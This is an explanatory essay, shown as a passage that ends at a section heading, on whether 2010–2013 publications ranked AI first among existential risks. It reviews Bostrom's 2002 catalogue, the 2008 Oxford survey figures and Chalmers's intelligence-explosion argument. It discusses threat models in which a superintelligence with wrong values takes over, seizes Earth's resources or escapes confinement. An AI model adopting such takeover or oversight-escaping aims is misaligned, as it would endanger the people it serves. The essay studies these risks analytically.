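# Publications of 2010 to 2013 and the Ranking of AI as the Top Existential Risk

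## What would it mean to rank AI first, and where did it stand in 2008?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other outcome that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and a field of research has since grown up around it. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2010 and 2013 a handful of publications, together with the launch of a research centre at Cambridge, made AI a prominent subject in that field. People often remember them as the documents that ranked AI first among the threats to humanity, although most of them contain no such ranking. In order of date, they are:

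- 2010: "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", by the philosopher David Chalmers, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
- 2012: two review chapters from the Singularity Institute, one of them by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.
- 2012: the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.
- 2013: "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", by Bostrom, in the journal *Global Policy*.

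Two organisations recur in this history. The Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford University in 2005 with Bostrom as its director, studied how future technologies might affect the human condition. The Singularity Institute, a Californian group that researched AI risk, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

### The terms, and Good's argument

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a worldwide disaster, such as one that kills a billion people, whether or not humanity survives it. The Future of Humanity Institute's introductory web page *Global Catastrophic Risks* counted a disaster with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe. It excluded one with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, and set no exact threshold between them.

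An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. An existential catastrophe, however, might kill nobody. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classed a world government that halted technological progress for ever as an existential disaster because humanity would never realise its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept essentially the same definition.

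Human-level AI is a machine at least as capable as an average human across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human across nearly all such tasks. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the example of a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. An intelligence explosion, which Chalmers calls the singularity, is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable successor.

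The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) reports that Good had already described the process in 1959, and that Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.

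Chalmers argues that if humans were able to design the first such machine, then that machine, being a better designer, can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine designs the better machine it is capable of designing, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, with humans far behind.

These steps don't show that the outcome would be bad. Good (1965) hoped for the opposite, and opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The danger is that the machine might not meet a condition at the end of his passage on the intelligence explosion, which appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* The machine would be the last invention that humans need ever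 make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

To argue that an intelligence explosion is an existential risk, an author also needs a claim about what the machine would do. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) offered one on behalf of the Singularity Institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They expected the machine to be indifferent to humans rather than malicious, but human survival requires scarce resources, and an AI may have other uses for them. Even if that is right, ranking AI above nuclear war or pandemics also requires judging how probable each disaster is.

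### Likelihood, priority and attention

Calling AI the top existential risk can mean three things. It can be a ranking by likelihood, meaning that AI is more likely than any other hazard to cause an existential catastrophe. It can be a ranking by priority, meaning that further effort on AI would do more good than the same effort on any other hazard. Or it can mean only that researchers, funders and journalists pay more attention to AI than to any other hazard.

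A ranking of hazards by probability can easily differ from a ranking by how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that one hazard has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century and another has a 1% chance, and that ten million dollars would lower the first to 4.9% or the second to 0.5%. The first hazard ranks higher by probability, but the money would reduce risk five times as much if spent on the second. Bostrom took both considerations into account in 2002, when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is probable and if human action can change that probability. He also noted that some of the lesser risks are fairly cheap to counter, for instance by mapping asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth.

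The attention a risk receives need not match either of the other two. Bostrom complained in the same paper that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. Chalmers observed in 2010 that discussion of the intelligence explosion had taken place largely outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. A publication could do a lot to bring the subject into universities without arguing that AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

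To judge whether a document supports a ranking, it helps to ask whether the author compares AI with at least one other hazard, whether the author gives a probability, and whether the evidence is historical data, a model, a survey of opinion, or only an argument. A persuasive account of how AI could destroy humanity is a reason to take AI seriously, but it is not enough to rank AI above engineered viruses, since there may be an equally persuasive account of how they could do so.

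### Bostrom's catalogue of 2002

Bostrom did make a comparison of this kind in 2002. He sorted existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises and then gradually loses what people value.

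He listed eleven bangs:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accident with a particle accelerator
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
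11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom tried to rank the scenarios roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Superintelligence came fourth, just above engineered viruses. He estimated a probability only for existential disaster as a whole. He thought a figure below 25% would be misguided and the best estimate might be considerably higher.

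The evidence for AI's place in the list is thin. Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is one short paragraph, in which the makers of the first superintelligence mistakenly give it the wrong goal. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This illustrates how things could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

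Bostrom ranked engineered viruses one place lower and cited an experiment as evidence. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a mousepox strain that killed every infected animal and about half of the vaccinated ones. He gave a longer argument for nanotechnology, which he ranked first, saying that mature molecular nanotechnology would allow people to build self-replicating robots the size of bacteria. Such a weapon seemed much easier to develop than a defence against it, and its materials and factories would be harder to monitor than those for nuclear weapons. This argument has more structure than the one about superintelligence, though it also concerns a technology that did not exist.

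Fourth place also understates how much of the catalogue involves AI. Among the shrieks, an "upload", a human mind running on a computer, ranks first; it improves itself until it dominates everyone else. A flawed superintelligence appears again in second place, this time taking over and carrying out faulty goals. Third is a repressive world government, which Bostrom thought a small group might establish by controlling the first superintelligence. He judged that the shrieks had substantial probability. If he had added AI's share of the shrieks to its share of the bangs, AI might have ranked above nuclear war or even nanotechnology, but nobody can do that sum without numbers. The order also depends partly on how finely the scenarios are divided, and nanotechnology too has two entries among the bangs.

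Bostrom also saw benefits in AI, and he wanted superintelligence to be developed early. Humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, he reasoned, and it could help with other dangers, for example by shortening the period in which nanotechnological weapons existed without adequate defences. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, though it would make uploading easier, and uploading might turn out to be the better route to superintelligence. Good had made a similar case for developing superintelligence early in 1965.

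### The Oxford survey of 2008

Six years later, the Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at its conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the results in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The survey asked for each person's best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. The table gives the median answers, and its last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

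| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction divided by 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
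| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

For the overall risk of extinction before 2100, the median was 19%.

AI's rank depends on the number of deaths considered. For a million deaths, it ranked seventh of the eight hazards, above only a nanotechnology accident. For a billion deaths, it tied for fifth with natural pandemics. For extinction, it tied for first with nanotechnology weapons, one percentage point above all wars combined. So a survey from before 2010 did put AI at the top by likelihood of extinction, though jointly, and its small lead over war means little because the answers were guesses.

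Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They expected the answers to reflect ordinary optimism and pessimism as well as several biases. Among these biases were the tendencies to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic) and to assign more probability to something after seeing it broken down into parts (unpacking bias).

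Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. Suppose that 40 people gave a figure for extinction caused by AI and another 20 left a blank because they thought it impossible. (These numbers are invented, since Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people responded.) The median of the 40 figures would be 5%, as reported. With the 20 zeros included, the median would fall between the tenth and eleventh lowest of the 40 figures, which could be far below 5%.

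The list of hazards was deliberately incomplete. It omitted climate change and totalitarian world government, which several respondents wrote in. The categories also overlap, because "all wars" includes nuclear wars and would include a war with nanotechnological weapons. The survey asked about the total number of people killed by AI but only about the single biggest pandemic, which lowers the figures for pandemics at the lower severities. It also counted only deaths, so its extinction question omitted the outcomes that Bostrom had called shrieks, in which a flawed superintelligence takes over but people may survive. The survey may therefore understate existential risk from AI, even if every respondent judged extinction correctly.

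Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks, and cautioned that their views did not necessarily represent those of the wider expert community. The programme in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists 21 lectures. Three dealt with asteroids, comets and other cosmic threats, two with nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism, and others with influenza, biotechnology, climate change and social collapse. One, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, was about AI, and another was about molecular manufacturing. If the audience resembled the speakers, most respondents were guessing about AI without having specialised in it. That makes it less likely that the 5% estimate was inflated by AI specialists exaggerating the risk they study, but it also means that the estimate reflects little specialist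 knowledge.

People who attend a conference on catastrophe may also be more worried than most. Bostrom raised a similar concern about books in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), noting that authors who think the threats are severe are presumably more likely to write books about them. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Both estimates covered total risk, with no separate figure for AI. Tonn and Stiefel went further in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013), finding that no estimate of the risk of human extinction up to that time rested on a rigorous method.

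### Why AI rises when only extinction counts

Even so, the survey is useful for seeing how AI can come first on one measure and near the bottom on another. Extinction would involve more than a billion deaths, so its probability is the product of two numbers: the chance that the hazard kills at least a billion people, and the chance that, having killed a billion, it goes on to kill everyone. In symbols, with *E* for extinction and *B* for at least a billion deaths from the same hazard,

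P(*E*) = P(*B*) × P(*E* given *B*).

The second number is therefore the estimate for extinction divided by the estimate for a billion deaths. The last column of the table shows it for each hazard.

The clearest contrast is between AI and natural pandemics. Both had a median estimate of 5% for a billion deaths, but the median for extinction was 5% for AI and 0.05% for natural pandemics. The ratio of the extinction estimate to the billion-death estimate is therefore 1 for AI and 0.01 for natural pandemics, so on these figures only one in a hundred pandemics of that size would cause human extinction. This ratio accounts for the whole hundredfold difference between their extinction estimates. Respondents thought war was six times as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but its ratio is only 0.13, so its extinction estimate is slightly below AI's.

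The survey did not ask for reasons, but a plausible one is that wars and epidemics tend to leave survivors. Armies run out of weapons or stop fighting, and a disease spreads less easily as fewer people are left to infect. A superintelligence with goals that conflict with human survival would have no obvious reason to stop after killing a billion people. Yudkowsky and colleagues described a similar danger, in which machines might take over the Earth's energy and materials for their own ends. People who accept that picture will give AI a higher ratio than those who think a malfunctioning AI could be halted partway.

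The ratios are only a rough guide, however, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. For example, one person might give AI a 50% chance of killing a billion people and a 5% chance of causing extinction, a second might give 5% and 5%, and a third 1% and 0.1%. The median is 5% on both questions, so the ratio of the medians is 1, even though two of the three people think an AI disaster that killed a billion would lead to extinction only one time in ten. The real respondents may have agreed more than this, but we can't tell from the medians alone. The ratios are also less reliable because different people may have skipped different questions, and because people tend to guess in round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

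AI had no such prominence in the 2008 material, in either priority or attention. Asked for recommendations for policymakers, several survey respondents called for nuclear disarmament or smaller arsenals, and there was much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. Respondents disagreed about AI and other emerging technologies. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the technology ended up in the right hands.

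The day after the conference, many of the same people met with British officials to discuss what governments should do. Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists six recommendations from that meeting, on topics including highly enriched uranium, climate legislation, emerging biotechnologies and better forecasting. None mentions AI, although Yudkowsky was among the participants. Nuclear terrorism had its own session, in which William Potter, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, said he found it implausible that non-state groups could threaten humanity with extinction by nuclear means in the near term.

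## What did Chalmers argue in 2010?

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, came to AI through the study of minds. He first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University, and he defended the idea on Australian television in 1996. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a two-day conference that the Singularity Institute held in New York, spurred him to develop it. He was then director of the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) announced him among the leading speakers.

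### From a conference talk to a journal

Wood (2009) summarised the talk the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*. In the talk, Chalmers already distinguished three levels of machine intelligence and compared four ways of reaching them. He thought direct programming would be really hard and learning would still be hard, saw no way to extend brain emulation, and thought simulated evolution the most likely to work. He was less definite in the published paper, where he doubted only direct programming.

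Over the following months Chalmers gave versions of the talk at the US military academy at West Point and at several universities. He spoke at Oxford in May 2010, at a lecture organised by the Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. When he put a draft online that spring, he described himself as "still an amateur on these topics" in a notice reproduced in Integral Options' *David Chalmers* (2010). After a talk at the City University of New York, one listener complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that he "reads too much science fiction".

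The 59-page paper appeared later in 2010 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers said he wanted to clarify a discussion that had often lacked rigour and bring it to academic philosophers and scientists who might contribute. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue at the closing party of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The response eventually filled two issues. Awret credits Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity.

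The venue also helps to explain what the paper covers. Its third part is about whether a mind uploaded to a computer would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person. Readers of a consciousness journal would expect those questions more than a comparison of AI with pandemics or asteroids.

### The argument in outline

Chalmers uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument then runs:

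1. Barring what he calls defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

He calls the first three lines the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would be one.

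The conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, so it is much weaker than a forecast. Someone could accept every step and still think superintelligence unlikely because they expect a war or a ban. Chalmers said he was not attempting a knockdown argument. He wanted opponents to have to say which premise they rejected.

### Reaching human level

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first concerns whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, as the heart's do, and that humans will before long be able to emulate it. An emulation that behaved like a human would, he argues, count as AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

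The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had denied that a computer could match human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block had objected that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers responds by measuring intelligence by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. This reply is especially relevant to danger, because a machine could design a weapon without having any experiences. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical helps to drive the brain and resists emulation. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

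The emulation argument is better at showing that AI is possible than at showing when it will arrive. Chalmers supports its second step by claiming that a simulation can, in principle, follow physical processes as closely as one likes. He relies on the general progress of biology and computing to support the claim that humans will build such a simulation within centuries.

The second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers concedes that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, and claims only a prima facie case. He does not estimate how much computation an artificial version would take.

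Chalmers also acknowledged that AI researchers had repeatedly greeted new methods with optimism and then been disappointed. Many of their predictions had looked reasonable at the time, so he thought the failures should make people revise their expectations. He still judged that the balance of considerations distinctly favoured the eventual possibility of AI.

### From human level to beyond it

The extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, its makers will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI+. Both of these steps follow from the definition, so the premise depends on whether the first AI will come from such a method.

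A method that creates human-level intelligence might not lead to superintelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to produce geniuses by doing it better. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that Chalmers, in his talk, rejected emulation as the path to superintelligence. This leaves a gap in his 2010 paper, because emulation is one of his two reasons for expecting human-level AI.

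Chalmers argues that emulation, which may not be extendible itself, would help researchers find a method that is. Emulated scientists could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and experiments on emulated brains could reveal how thinking works. The other routes look extendible from the start, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers could refine a learning algorithm or an artificial evolutionary process after its first success. Chalmers adds that people might reach AI+ by enhancing human brains, for instance with implants, though he expects biology to limit how far that could go.

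Chalmers does not find it very plausible that humans are already at the limit of possible intelligence, or that they can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more so. An opponent could argue either point, but it would be quite a coincidence if the limit were exactly at the human level.

### The induction and the proportionality thesis

The amplification premise carries Good's reasoning, and Chalmers turns it into a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Let δ be the amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is a creation of AIₙ and exceeds it by at least δ. The steps are:

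1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above zero, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

The first step is true by definition. To ensure that the third holds, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. Repeated increases by the same ratio must eventually reach any fixed multiple.

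The second step is the contentious one. It requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers. If the thesis is true, AI₁ can design something at least 10% more intelligent than anything they could design. They could design AI₁, so AI₁ can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same.

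Chalmers describes how this might fail, with a 10% gain yielding only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares the two cases, setting the original designers' intelligence at 1.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain that halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
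| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, which passes 100 times at the forty-ninth generation. If the gain instead halves with each generation, the percentages 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20, and compounding raises the total only slightly, to about 21%. Each machine in that sequence is still more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds that limit.

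Small departures from proportionality also change the outcome greatly. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times the starting value. Such a machine might be formidable, but the increase is far less than hundredfold. Good's observation that a better designer can design a better machine is true in all three cases, so it can't by itself show that an explosion would occur.

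Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within one class of systems that humans can reach, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. To support it, he points to differences among humans. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. If that pattern continued, a 10% gain could lead to one well above 10%. But this is a single comparison between people, and it leaves out the colleagues and earlier mathematicians whose work Turing drew on. It also gives little guidance about machines far more capable than any human.

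The meaning of "10% more intelligent" also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. On a logarithmic scale, for example, constant 10% gains become equal steps, so each step is a smaller percentage of the total than the last. He answers that the scale must agree well enough with ordinary judgements of intelligence. Nobody had such a scale for machines beyond the human level, so the table can only illustrate the logic of the argument.

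The induction also doesn't determine how long each generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years, longer than Chalmers's "within decades". He therefore adds that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. In his extreme example, each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. To an outside observer, the generations last two years, one year, six months and so on, so an unlimited number fit into four years. He doesn't expect this literally, because physics limits both speed and intelligence, but he thinks humans are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

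### A version without intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or that one scale could cover both humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. *H* is a capacity people care about that rises once *G* has risen far enough. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* a particular kind of reasoning.

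Write *G*(*x*) for the amount of the first capacity that a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) for the highest amount in any system that *x* could create. Humans must be able to create something with more *G* than they have. And whenever a system *a* in the resulting chain has more *G* than a system *b*, its creative power must be greater by at least the same ratio:

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

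If the first machine has δ times as much *G* as humans do, then the *n*th machine can have at least δⁿ times as much. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase in *G* again takes 49 generations. *H* may grow more slowly than *G*. If a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, it takes 73 generations.

This version no longer assumes a general measure of intelligence, but it still needs the inequality, which is the proportionality thesis applied to a narrower ability. Its advantage is that it leads people to ask which abilities would grow. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy, and he considers it a substantive question how each is linked to a self-amplifying capacity. Some links could be indirect, since a machine that is not itself happy might be good at designing happy ones. He suspects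 that enough capacities would rise together to make any explosion interesting.

In assessing AI as an existential risk, the ability to create weapons or seize power matters more than most other abilities. Chalmers gives no separate argument that this ability would grow along with programming ability. It plausibly would, since better software would presumably help with creating weapons and seizing power, but an explosion in programming ability alone would not prove it.

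### What might prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. They include an upper limit on intelligence close to the human level, an inability of humans to build anything smarter than themselves, and diminishing returns, which he considers perhaps the most serious. He adds that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Machines that improve by small steps might also get stuck at a design that no small change improves. He thinks this is less likely because designs can vary in so many ways, and because a designer can sometimes see a better design that small steps would not reach and switch to it directly.

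With a correlation obstacle, programming ability might increase greatly while the abilities people care about stayed much the same. A manifestation obstacle would arise if humans or machines had the capacity to go further but never used it, which could be because of circumstances, such as a disaster or an energy shortage, or because of motives.

Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. As the explosion approached, most people might not want to create AI, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, because their designers had made them reluctant or because they saw that successors would not be in their interests. But if the first AI+ strongly valued creating still greater machines, an explosion might be inevitable.

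A discussion at West Point gave Chalmers some reason to doubt that governments would prevent the creation of AI. He asked cadets and staff whether the United States might do so because of the risks. Their consensus was that it would not, since holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built AI first. Although this was one conversation at one academy, it illustrates why caution might not prevail, since each country might prefer that nobody built AI but still build it for fear that another would.

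### When he expected human-level AI

Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades (by 2040). He put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. Other writers had named much earlier dates. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave 2021 for the singularity, an estimate he later dropped. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

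Chalmers was more cautious because he thought the main bottleneck was software. He believed nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so projections of computer speed were a poor guide. He also had the impression that most neuroscientists considered forecasts of brain emulation too optimistic. In a comment on Philosophy of Brains' *The Singularity and Simulation*, Richard Brown recalled hearing Chalmers give an even looser estimate in New York. Brown remembered him saying that AI might come within 3,000 years and that people who expected it within about 50 were a little too optimistic.

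These are one philosopher's judgements, not based on a model or survey. Expectations have also become more volatile since then. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts had lengthened their forecasts, but opinion swung back within months as evidence of faster progress accumulated.

His figure also covers only human-level AI. He gives no probability that an intelligence explosion would follow, or that a defeater would prevent one.

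### What he said about danger

Chalmers names "an end to the human race" among the potential dangers of an intelligence explosion, along with an arms race between warring machines and the power to destroy the planet. In the same passage, he lists potential benefits, including a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty. He leaves open whether the outcome would be good or bad.

Part of Chalmers's reason is a philosophical distinction between what would be good for us and the people we care about and what would be good from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humanity altogether, that would plausibly be bad for us. But someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity could argue that it would be good from a neutral standpoint.

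Chalmers's firmest statement about danger is conditional. He writes that if a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values, we can expect disaster by the standard of our own values. If the machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, he argues, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. Yudkowsky and colleagues made much the same point in 2010.

The likelihood that a superintelligence would have the wrong values depends partly on an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that reason does not dictate goals, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality grows with intelligence, a superintelligence might be benign whatever its makers intended. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain.

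His proposals follow from this concern about values. He would prefer the first advanced AI to come from emulating or enhancing human brains, since it would then have roughly human values, whose faults people at least understand. Failing that, designers should try to make machines value human survival and well-being, and other things people value, such as peace and scientific progress. But a machine that wanted to fulfil human values might do so by changing them. He also suggests making early systems averse to creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation. Yudkowsky had advocated a mathematical proof that a machine and all its successors will stay friendly. Chalmers regards this as an ideal that the first advanced systems are unlikely to meet. He recommends confining early systems while people study them, though he doubts that any confinement would hold a superintelligence.

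Competition between companies or armies could lead developers to ignore such precautions, as Chalmers recognises, but he largely leaves that problem aside.

Chalmers's paper does not give a probability of catastrophe and is compatible with either a low or a high one. To calculate one from his estimate, we would need to know how likely human-level AI is to lead to superintelligence, and how likely that superintelligence is to have fatal values. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of superintelligence before 2100 is 60%. If one superintelligence in a hundred would cause human extinction, the risk is 0.6%, lower than the Oxford survey's median estimates for war (4%) and engineered pandemics (2%). If one in two would, the risk is 30%, far above the estimate for any hazard in the survey.

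Chalmers also doesn't compare the likelihood or severity of an AI catastrophe with that of other hazards. He mentions nuclear war and a nanotechnology accident involving "gray goo" (runaway self-replicating machines) as events that might prevent AI by setting back or ending technological progress. He can't rule this out, or the possibility that AI systems will themselves cause such disasters.

Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion would be one of the most important events in the planet's history, so even a small chance of one makes it worth considering what form it might take and whether people could improve the outcome. This is a sensible reason to study the subject, but it would also justify work on engineered viruses or nuclear war, and it offers no way to choose among them. In a 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers suggested that a 1% chance within a century would warrant at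 least a hundred people thinking hard about it, and he was content for millions to keep thinking about the environment.

Chalmers later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That is a stronger claim than he made in 2010, but it still places AI beside those hazards rather than above them.

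## What did the 2012 review chapters add?

Chalmers had wanted opponents to say which of his premises they rejected. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer collection, Eden, Moor and their fellow editors asked economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and futurists what they meant by a singularity and how evidence could count for or against it. Their fifteen questions included how likely an intelligence explosion is and what its consequences might be, but none was about how its dangers compare with those of nuclear war, pandemics or any other hazard.

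Staff of the Singularity Institute wrote both review chapters. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon contributed "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) discusses what goals a superintelligence should have. Both chapters mainly collect other people's arguments and findings, and neither reports a new experiment. The institute already regarded AI as dangerous, and the chapters argue that case rather than survey the field neutrally. The book also has a section for sceptics and prints critical commentaries after many of the chapters.

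The main chapter originally had a different pair of authors, Salamon and Bostrom, who summarised the argument in a 2011 abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, with the same subtitle. Bostrom appears in the published chapter only in its citations and acknowledgements. The chapter leaves the speed of the transition to superintelligence open, whereas Salamon and Bostrom thought that relatively few scenarios would lack a fairly rapid one. They pointed to earlier accelerations in history, which the chapter omits. They wrote that in early prehistory humanity needed about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes.

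Muehlhauser and Salamon make three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, whereas a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

The first two cover the same ground as Chalmers's premises. The third goes further, because Chalmers had left open whether the outcome would be good or bad.

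### Human-level AI before 2100

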